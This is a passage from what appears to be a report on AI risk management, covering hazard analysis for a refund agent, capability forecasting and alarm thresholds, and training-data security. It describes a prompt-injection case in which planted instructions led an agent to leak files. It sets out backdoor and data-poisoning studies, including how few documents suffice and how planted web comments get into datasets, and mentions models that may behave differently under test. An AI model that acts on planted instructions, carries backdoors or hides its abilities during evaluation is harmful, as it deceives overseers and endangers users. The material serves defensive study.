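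Scores also vary between people. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy in Britain, individual scores for 17 of 34 failures differed by more than five points on at least one scale. The group later settled on agreed scores, but a table of those scores hides the disagreement. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* describes a radiotherapy exercise across several institutions. Participants found it harder to agree on detection than on severity or likelihood, so the shop should probably trust its detection scores least.

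Lack of time is another obstacle. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a six-month trial in children's hospital care, where staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven because participants had no time.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen although every component works as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for these by examining how the parts of a system control one another. Unlike FMEA, it does not score likelihood. The analyst works in four steps:

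1. List the people the system affects and what they value, and turn each value into a possible loss.
2. Draw who or what controls each part, with the commands going out and the feedback coming back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time or to continue it for too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, and write a requirement that prevents it.

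For the shop, the most important command is "issue refund". The agent could fail to issue one when a customer has returned the goods, send the money to a card that wasn't used for the order, or issue the refund before the returned parcel arrives. It could also pay twice. Suppose the payment provider takes a minute to confirm a refund, which is within its normal limits, but the agent has instructions to retry after 30 seconds. The customer would get two refunds even though neither part is broken, so a team that examined each component separately could easily miss the problem.

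Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply STPA to agents that use tools. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. No attacker is involved. Doshi and colleagues propose turning the resulting requirements into rules that separate software enforces before each tool call, so that safety does not depend on the model following instructions. Their four kinds of rule would suit the shop well:

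- **Block:** never refund to a card other than the one that paid.
- **Require:** always look up the order first.
- **Allow:** pay refunds of up to $100 that match the order record.
- **Confirm:** ask a member of staff about larger ones.

They tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. A checking program quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the model had no rules. After rules were added, it found none, though it searched only sequences of limited length. They had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents. This type of guarantee also covers only the hazards that someone thought to write down.

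In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to the development of a text-to-image system. Each method identified 22 possible problems in the data-processing stage. Both showed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA showed that the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis and did not have detailed information about the model. The researchers did not check how many of the predicted problems later occurred.

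### Pre-mortems, taxonomies and incident databases

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. The exercise requires the plan and people who know it, and it produces a set of failure stories to investigate. Majumdar and colleagues recommend holding one before development begins, and suggest also imagining a system that succeeds technically but fails commercially or socially. Someone from the shop's support desk might write that staff, facing a long queue, approved every refund the agent sent them. Doshi and colleagues also mention that people stop reading confirmation requests when they receive too many. No one appears to have published a measurement of how many real problems pre-mortems find in AI projects.

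Taxonomies help a team find risks it would not have thought of itself. The team can go through a public catalogue of AI risks, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository or IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and keep the entries that might apply to its system. The shop might notice that the agent will affect its support staff's jobs, which a data-flow diagram does not show. Catalogues range from ten risks to thousands, and Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that they can give a misleading sense of completeness.

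The shop's staff could search the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor for incidents involving similar products, and record what triggered each one, who was harmed and which control failed. Cases from other fields can be useful too. Doshi and colleagues describe one on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish them. The staff can adapt this case to their own product by imagining instructions planted in a delivery note that lead the agent to pay out money.

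Many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the incidents that drew the most attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the worst. They also cannot include events that have never happened. Nobody seems to have measured how much searching a taxonomy or an incident database adds to the other methods.

### Two entries in the risk register

A risk register is the document where a team records what it found and what it decided. Ziosi and colleagues say it should also include the scope, the assumptions, the method of identification and a history of changes. Two of the shop's entries might look like this:

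| | R1: unjustified refund | R2: wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A customer persuades the agent to pay a refund the shop does not owe | The agent turns away a customer who is owed a refund |
| Found by | STRIDE (elevation of privilege) | STPA (omitted command) |
| Assumptions | 20,000 invalid requests a year | 80,000 valid requests a year |
| Likelihood | 10% of invalid requests, or 2,000 a year | 4% of valid requests, or 3,200 a year |
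| Severity | $50 each; $100,000 a year for the shop | $50 each; $160,000 a year for customers |
| Controls | Refund service checks each request against the order record; staff approve refunds over $100 | Agent can approve a refund but not refuse one; staff decide the rest |
| Residual risk | 2%, or $20,000 a year | 0.25%, or $10,000 a year |
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of customer support |
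| Version and next review | Version 1; before launch and after any change of model | Version 1; before launch and after any change of refund policy |

The team could easily have left out R2, because wrongful refusals save the shop $160,000 a year and a register of the company's losses alone would show no risk. They included it because the first step of STPA required them to list customers among the people who could lose something.

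The controls would also create work for staff, who would have to decide roughly 22,800 cases a year (the 19,600 invalid requests that the agent does not pay and the 3,200 valid ones it would have refused). At five minutes each, this would take 1,900 hours, about one full-time job. The shop may still think the agent worthwhile, but it should know this before paying for the fine-tuning.

All of these percentages are guesses. If the true figure for R1 is anywhere from 2% to 30%, the loss before controls is between $20,000 and $300,000. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can make such uncertain estimates look precise, so the register should also state the range. Results from testing the finished agent can later replace some of the guesses.

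### Do language models help?

Much of this work involves going through long lists, a task language models seem well suited to. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity-management system. ChatGPT was too unreliable to carry out STPA alone, but when the collaboration between person and model was carefully designed, the results could be better than those of human experts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on STPA tasks, judged against analyses that engineers and researchers had made for real systems.

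Other results are less encouraging. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested how well eight models, in 52 configurations, sorted threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts. If a model lowered every score equally, the risks would keep the same ranking, but a company that acts on every risk above a fixed score would act on fewer risks. The five models, which include ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

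All four studies compare models with people or with the categories of a method. None shows whether a model's list of risks predicts what later goes wrong, and the evidence from hospitals suggests that a list can agree with experts without doing so.

A tool that analyses risks can also create them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is released with unresolved errors. If the shop used a language model to draft its risk register, someone would need to check what information the model received and which version wrote each entry.

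### When nobody can list the uses

The shop can do all this because it knows what its agent is for. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a specific task, since it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. The developer of the open-weight model that the shop downloads has this difficulty, because its customers may build refund agents, tutors or hacking tools.

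According to Ziosi and colleagues, most AI risk-management standards were written for narrow systems, and several of their steps work poorly for general-purpose models. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The system's boundary is unclear when other companies fine-tune the model and connect it to their own tools, and there is no standard way to list everything a product depends on. FMEA and similar techniques suit systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. The controls are also so new that teams have little experience to draw on when they record residual risk in a register.

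One way to find risks before a model is built is to list its uses in broad groups. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and to track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet. It also tells developers to revisit these risks before each major investment, while they can still stop.

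Developers can also work backwards from a harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which analysts choose representative scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small company, and divide each into steps. They estimate how often attackers succeed at each step without AI, and then how much a model would help. Researchers have applied the method to nine cybersecurity scenarios. It avoids the need to list every use, but it misses any harm that nobody chose as a scenario.

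Companies can also divide the work. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that a model's own risks, such as its tendency to invent facts, need to be identified only once, and that each customer then adds the risks of its own use. The shop could then concentrate on the risks of handling refunds. This works only if the developer publishes what it knows, and Piorkowski and colleagues note that buyers often get little more than a white paper and some public test scores.

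A developer that cannot list a model's uses can instead list abilities, such as writing malicious code or persuading people, and ask what each would make possible. But before training, the developer has to predict which of those abilities the model will have.

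## Can dangerous capabilities be foreseen before or during training?

Before training a model, developers can forecast quite accurately how well it will predict text. They are much worse at forecasting whether it will be able to break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. Several methods exist for forecasting these capabilities, but none is reliable, so developers also test models during training and set warning thresholds below the level of ability that worries them.

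### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it guesses: the lower the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, the higher the loss. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the compute, meaning the total amount of arithmetic in the training run. For compute C, a common version is:

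L(C) = E + A / C^α

E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate by training small models. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 work made these laws well known, used a version without E and found that α was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above E, and a thousand times the compute removes about 29%. These gains are small but regular, so a developer can use the losses of small models to predict the loss of a large one. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

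Loss is easy to predict partly because it is an average over a huge number of guesses, most of them about ordinary words. Whether a model can write a working attack on a web browser may depend on a tiny fraction of those guesses. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging therefore hides useful information. It also points out that loss falls smoothly with scale, but some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse, so no simple family of curves fits them all.

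### Why steady progress can look sudden

Many dangerous tasks are long chains of steps in which one mistake can ruin the attempt. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, whatever happened in the others. Its chance of finishing is that probability multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
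| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer that counted only completed break-ins would see almost nothing at first, and then a leap from 12% to 67% as reliability per step went from 90% to 98%. A developer that scored each step would see steady improvement throughout. (Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so they may do better than the table suggests.)

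This arithmetic is central to a debate about "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly seem to have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under measures that give partial credit. If they are right, forecasters who know the steps in a task can measure a model's success at each one and calculate its chance of completing the whole task. But harm can still jump when the underlying ability grows smoothly, because an attack on a company's network that fails at step 19 may do little damage.

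Whole benchmarks behave in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to show the score it expects at each level of general ability. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. A benchmark with a steep curve works poorly as an alarm, because a model may go from failing most of the questions to passing most of them between one test and the next.

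Some jumps are real rather than artefacts of scoring. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that they brought a one-off rise in performance and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. A scaling law for the older models could not have predicted this, because developers had changed how they trained and ran the models as well as how much compute they used. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they answer, neither of which the formula above covers.

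### Extrapolating from existing models

The most direct way to forecast an ability is to train several small models, test them and extend the trend in their scores to larger models. Researchers used to do this in two stages, predicting loss from compute and then test scores from loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from the training budget. It reports that scores on several popular benchmarks rise predictably, including when the ratio of training data to model size changes. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for prompt length, using versions of Meta's Llama 2 modified to handle longer texts. Its fitted curves also worked for models left out of the fitting, across a thousandfold range of training compute.

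Small experiments need a developer's own training setup, but an outsider can instead collect the scores of many public models, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did in 2024. These models differ in much more than compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar pretraining compute vary widely after post-training, and that post-training on the test tasks can make progress look more predictable than it is. The paper therefore estimates a boundary, meaning a score near the top of what models achieve with a given amount of compute. This suits safety work better than an average, because a customer or thief who fine-tunes a model well will get closer to the boundary.

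Epoch AI forecasts general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 reasoning models that each set a record on release, and found a rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for earlier models. To estimate the uncertainty, it refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and allowed for the scatter of models around the line. Using data collected on 1 September 2026, it forecast a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The forecast was for only ten weeks ahead, but the interval is almost ten points wide, which is about eight months of progress at the trend rate.

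Extending a straight line is only one way to forecast capabilities. In its April report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly those within six months. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, but several accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not tell from the data how fast progress was going. The fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that did accelerate mostly covered mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Forecasters can apply that trend to hacking ability with some confidence, but skill at persuading people or guiding laboratory work is harder to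 check automatically and may follow a different trend.

### Fine-tuning and checkpoints

Small models may show no sign of an ability in ordinary tests, but fine-tuning them on the task can make the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different amounts of task data, measured how much earlier the ability appeared, and used this to estimate the scale at which it would appear without fine-tuning. On four standard language and mathematics benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would do better than guessing.

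A fourfold extrapolation is short compared with the ten-thousandfold extrapolation of GPT-4's loss, and working only "in some cases" is a serious limitation for a safety test. The method also requires examples of the task, so testing for a dangerous ability means assembling worked examples of dangerous behaviour and keeping them secure. Even when the forecast fails, fine-tuning is useful because it shows what an existing model could do if someone deliberately trained it for that ability.

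Testing checkpoints starts later but uses the actual model, so the developer can track its scores as training proceeds. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a separate small network on public checkpoints to predict later scores from past accuracy and the losses on individual pieces of text. Across 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped scaling laws. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

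An error of two or three points would matter a great deal for the 20-step break-in. If the forecast puts reliability per step at 95%, the chance of success is 36%. An error of 3.56 points in either direction would put the true chance between 17% and 75%. With the better method's error of 1.99 points, the range is 23% to 54%.

Checkpoint tests have two other drawbacks. They give no warning before training starts, when it is easiest to remove dangerous material from the data. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining also tends to look weaker than the finished product, because it has not had the post-training that brings out a model's abilities. A developer can reduce this second problem by briefly post-training some checkpoints before testing them.

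### Capability thresholds

Forecasts matter most to developers that have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards or a halt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes such thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Lawmakers have tended to use training compute instead. The EU's figure is 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports at 10^26. Compute has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but models trained with the same compute can differ widely, so it is only a crude guide to what a model can do.

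A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that companies often defined their thresholds loosely. Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model in its fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI was the only company to name the benchmarks it would use, but it had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

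Developers have reasons for leaving thresholds undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy on abilities for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". According to the policy, by the time a model has such an ability, evidence may show that stronger safeguards are unnecessary, for instance because the same ability helps defenders. Leaving the threshold undefined is reasonable, but it makes early warning harder because no one can set a warning level a fixed distance below it.

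### Why the alarm must sit below the threshold

A test result describes a model on the day of the test. If an ability doubles every d months and the developer tests every t months, the ability can grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) before anybody looks again. To be sure of a warning before the threshold, the developer has to set the alarm no higher than:

threshold × 2^(−t/d)

For an ability that doubles every four months and a test every three, this is 2^(−0.75), or about 59% of the threshold.

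METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If a developer has promised stronger security before any of its models reaches a time horizon of 40 hours, for example, it should set its alarm at about 24 hours. A model that scored 23 hours in January would reach about 39 by the next test in April, just under the threshold. If the alarm were set at 30 hours, a model that scored 25 in January would not trigger it and would reach 42 by April.

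The calculation assumes, first of all, that the pace stays the same. It has not. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By November 2026 it was roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. With a test every three months, the highest safe alarm moves as follows:

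| Doubling time | Period | Highest safe alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run average to 2025 | 74% of threshold |
| 185 days | 2024 | 71% |
| 135 days | 2025 | 63% |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 | 56% |

A developer that set its alarm at 74% and never revised it would now be relying on luck.

The formula also leaves no time to respond. If it takes a month to run the tests, argue about the results and turn on the safeguards, the ability grows for four months instead of three, and the alarm must be set at 50% of the threshold. The formula assumes smooth growth too, but abilities jump when new models are released. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. To catch a jump of that size, the alarm would have to be set at about 42% of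 the threshold.

Measurement error can be larger than all of this. METR's 95% interval for the successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the invented example, the best estimate would be half the alarm level while the top of the interval was well past the threshold. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and was often guessing how long people would need for them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. It would be safer to sound the alarm when the top of the interval reaches the alarm level, or when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds, say, 5%. Epoch AI's index now supports similar probability estimates. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a 72% probability that OpenAI's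 GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Even a precise test can underestimate a model if it does not bring out everything the model can do. Results depend on prompts and tools, and a short test may miss an ability that appears only rarely. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release.

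Finally, setting an alarm at a percentage of the threshold makes sense only for a quantity that grows by doubling, such as hours. The Epoch index rises by points, so its alarm has to be set a number of points below the threshold. Three months of progress is 3.5 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was 6.4 points wide, so the uncertainty about that model's score was greater than the progress the alarm was supposed to allow for.

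### An alarm that was hard to read

Anthropic's policy includes an early warning about AI that speeds up AI research. This speed-up matters for every other threshold because it shortens all the doubling times. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

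METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The threshold was therefore far enough below real danger to serve as a warning, but nobody could say for certain whether the models had reached it. METR (2026) had already objected, in its review of Anthropic's February report, that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

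Later figures were not much clearer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main benchmark result, which was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of two falls in the middle of that range. Anthropic could have avoided much of the ambiguity by setting a precautionary alarm at, say, 1.5, or by committing to act unless it could show that the figure was below two.

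### How past forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's ten-week forecast came due on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The model scored 174, about six points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it. That was almost exactly at the upper edge of the 90% interval. Epoch had changed its scoring method since making the forecast, which moved scores by about a point on average, so the model could have been on either side of the edge. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was inside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues call the new score "just one data point", and about one score in 20 should fall above a 90% interval anyway.

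The older trend gave a much worse forecast. Someone who in September 2024 extended the line for non-reasoning models would have expected a record of about 146 in November 2026 and a score of 174 in about 2031. A prediction interval would not have helped much, because it describes the scatter around a trend and assumes that the trend continues. Even with hindsight, the date of the acceleration is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

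Cotra's forecast is a useful check because it was numerical. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being over 40. By early March the best estimate was already 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. In November, Faisal reported that recent models could finish tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the outcome is at the upper end of her range with a month left in the year. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks to its tests.

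Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. He then found that progress was somewhat faster than usual, without any very large jumps. A year later, his forecast was too low. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about two times, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. These cases don't establish an error rate, because there are only a handful of them and people are more likely to write about a forecast that surprised them.

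### Are forecasts good enough to plan by?

The case for relying on forecasts is that planning doesn't need much precision. A developer deciding whether to hire security staff this year needs to know whether a threshold is months or many years away, and trends have usually been good enough for that since reasoning models appeared. The EU's Code of Practice accepts a range instead of a single date for reaching the next risk tier. Some safeguards take a long time to build, so a developer who waits for certainty may not have them ready in time.

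However, the most reliable forecasts predict loss, general benchmarks or software tasks rather than danger, and high scores on these are an imperfect guide to real-world ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of its index. A model might also be more dangerous in one narrow field than its general score suggests. Outsiders see only released models, which can distort their forecasts. Mowshowitz points out that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The most important change, the arrival of reasoning models, broke the trend that a forecaster would have used.

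The objections rule out using a forecast to skip a test or to declare a future model safe, but they are weaker against using one to decide when to start work. Suppose the stronger security in the earlier example takes 12 months to install. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow eightfold in that time, so the developer has to start when its best model is at five hours, an eighth of the 40-hour threshold. A test result that far below the threshold would not seem urgent on its own, so only a forecast would give the developer a reason to start then.

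Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours in January 2026. Cotra's central forecast implied that models would reach 40 hours in the spring of 2027, but they appear to have reached it by November 2026. A developer that trusted her forecast and timed the work to finish in the spring would have been about half a year late. If it had instead waited for an alarm at 24 hours, it would have started after most of the year's progress.

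## How are training data, code and model weights protected?

AI developers have to protect the data a model learns from, the code and components they build it with, and the finished weights. Attackers mostly want to tamper with the data and code, and to steal the weights.

NIST's voluntary guidance on all three is SP 800-218A, whose full title is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It takes the agency's general framework for secure software, a list of 42 tasks, and adds six for AI:

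| New task | Asset | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Check data for poisoning, bias and tampering before using it | Data | High |
| Protect data from unauthorised access and changes | Data | High |
| Track where data came from, and record which data has no known origin | Data | Medium |
| Include adversarial examples in training and test data | Data | Medium |
| Protect weights and configuration settings from unauthorised access and changes | Weights | High |
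| Monitor development environments continuously for suspicious activity | All three | High |

Booth and colleagues add no new task specifically for code because the older framework was written for it, but they add AI-specific advice to many of that framework's tasks. Their guidance covers only cybersecurity and stops before deployment.

### How few documents can poison a model?

Attackers who poison training data often want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model looks normal. Pretraining data is especially exposed because much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

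Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per parameter, which is a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every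 combination three times, which made 72 models.

The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless, and the researchers could measure it without any post-training. They gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output. An increase of more than 50 meant the writing was visibly damaged.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to compromise any model. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models still wrote normally without it. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The table shows how far the result differs from the old assumption, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

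| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The number 250 is specific to this experiment, not a general constant. Gibberish is easy to plant, and Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant behaviours such as bypassing safety training. Souly and colleagues did get models to obey harmful requests they should refuse, but only by poisoning the data used for fine-tuning. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

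The largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones, and the study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. On that question, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models retained a planted behaviour more strongly, while *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a different behaviour.

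Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers. Anyone can write 250 documents, but it is hard to get them into a particular developer's dataset. The attacker also has to act first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

Graf and colleagues measured the first obstacle by simulating what happens to text that outsiders add to web pages through public comments. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that dataset builders use to remove junk. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 documents into a dataset would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an automated campaign could manage this. The filters let through 7.2% of ordinary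 comments, not much more than the planted ones, which suggests that they were mostly discarding low-quality pages rather than detecting poison.

### Provenance records and access limits

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the FBI and other agencies in four countries, describes how to keep this record. When a dataset arrives, staff compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the data changes. They digitally sign the hash and enter it in a log that allows additions but no deletions. Anyone who later edits the data signs the new version. Before training, staff compute the hash again and compare it with the one in the log.

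A developer can detect changes to a dataset by recording its hash on receipt and checking it again before and during training. If someone with access to the server later swaps 300 documents, the hash no longer matches, training stops, and staff can go back to the original version. The check can't detect tampered documents that were already in the dataset when the developer received it.

The NSA guidance warns that developers cannot assume web-scale datasets are free of malicious content. It recommends asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that theirs contain no *known* compromised data. A supplier could sign that in good faith without ever having checked for poisoned data. Booth and colleagues accept that nobody can trace the origin of all training data, so they ask developers to record the gaps. Even if the record prevents nothing, staff who have kept the data and its history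 have a chance of finding the cause when a model misbehaves, and can check which other models trained on the same source.

Booth and colleagues recommend giving each person and program only the access it needs, keeping sensitive data in approved environments and monitoring all training data for changes. These measures hinder a dishonest employee or an intruder on the developer's network, but they don't stop an outsider from publishing poisoned text on the web for the developer to collect.

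### Screening the data, then the model

Screening training data is the main defence against an outsider who plants poisoned text, because it increases the number of documents the attacker needs. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model and a filter catches 90% of them, the attacker has to get 2,500 documents as far as the filter. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs 25,000. The developer can tolerate many false alarms, because losing 1% of a huge dataset does little harm unless the lost text is all of one kind, such as security manuals.

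High catch rates are hard to achieve, though. Hu and colleagues point out that poisoned text can make up a tiny part of the data and read like ordinary prose, so filters have little to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. However, most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which few attackers could arrange. Developers also filter data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, which is easier in one respect because they know what topics to look for.

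If poisoned data gets into training, the developer can still search the trained model for a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to test this. It assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never found it. A cruder method, which tried about 24,000 candidate strings one at a time, found it wherever the backdoor worked well.

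That success is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could try every word in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also found that many poisoned models had become unusually easy to manipulate into answering requests they would normally refuse, with or without the trigger. A developer could treat that as a reason to investigate.

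Booth and colleagues tell organisations to scan all AI models for backdoors and give the task high priority. I agree with that priority, but nobody can currently be confident that a scan has found every backdoor, so a risk register should treat a clean scan as weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Downloaded models that run code

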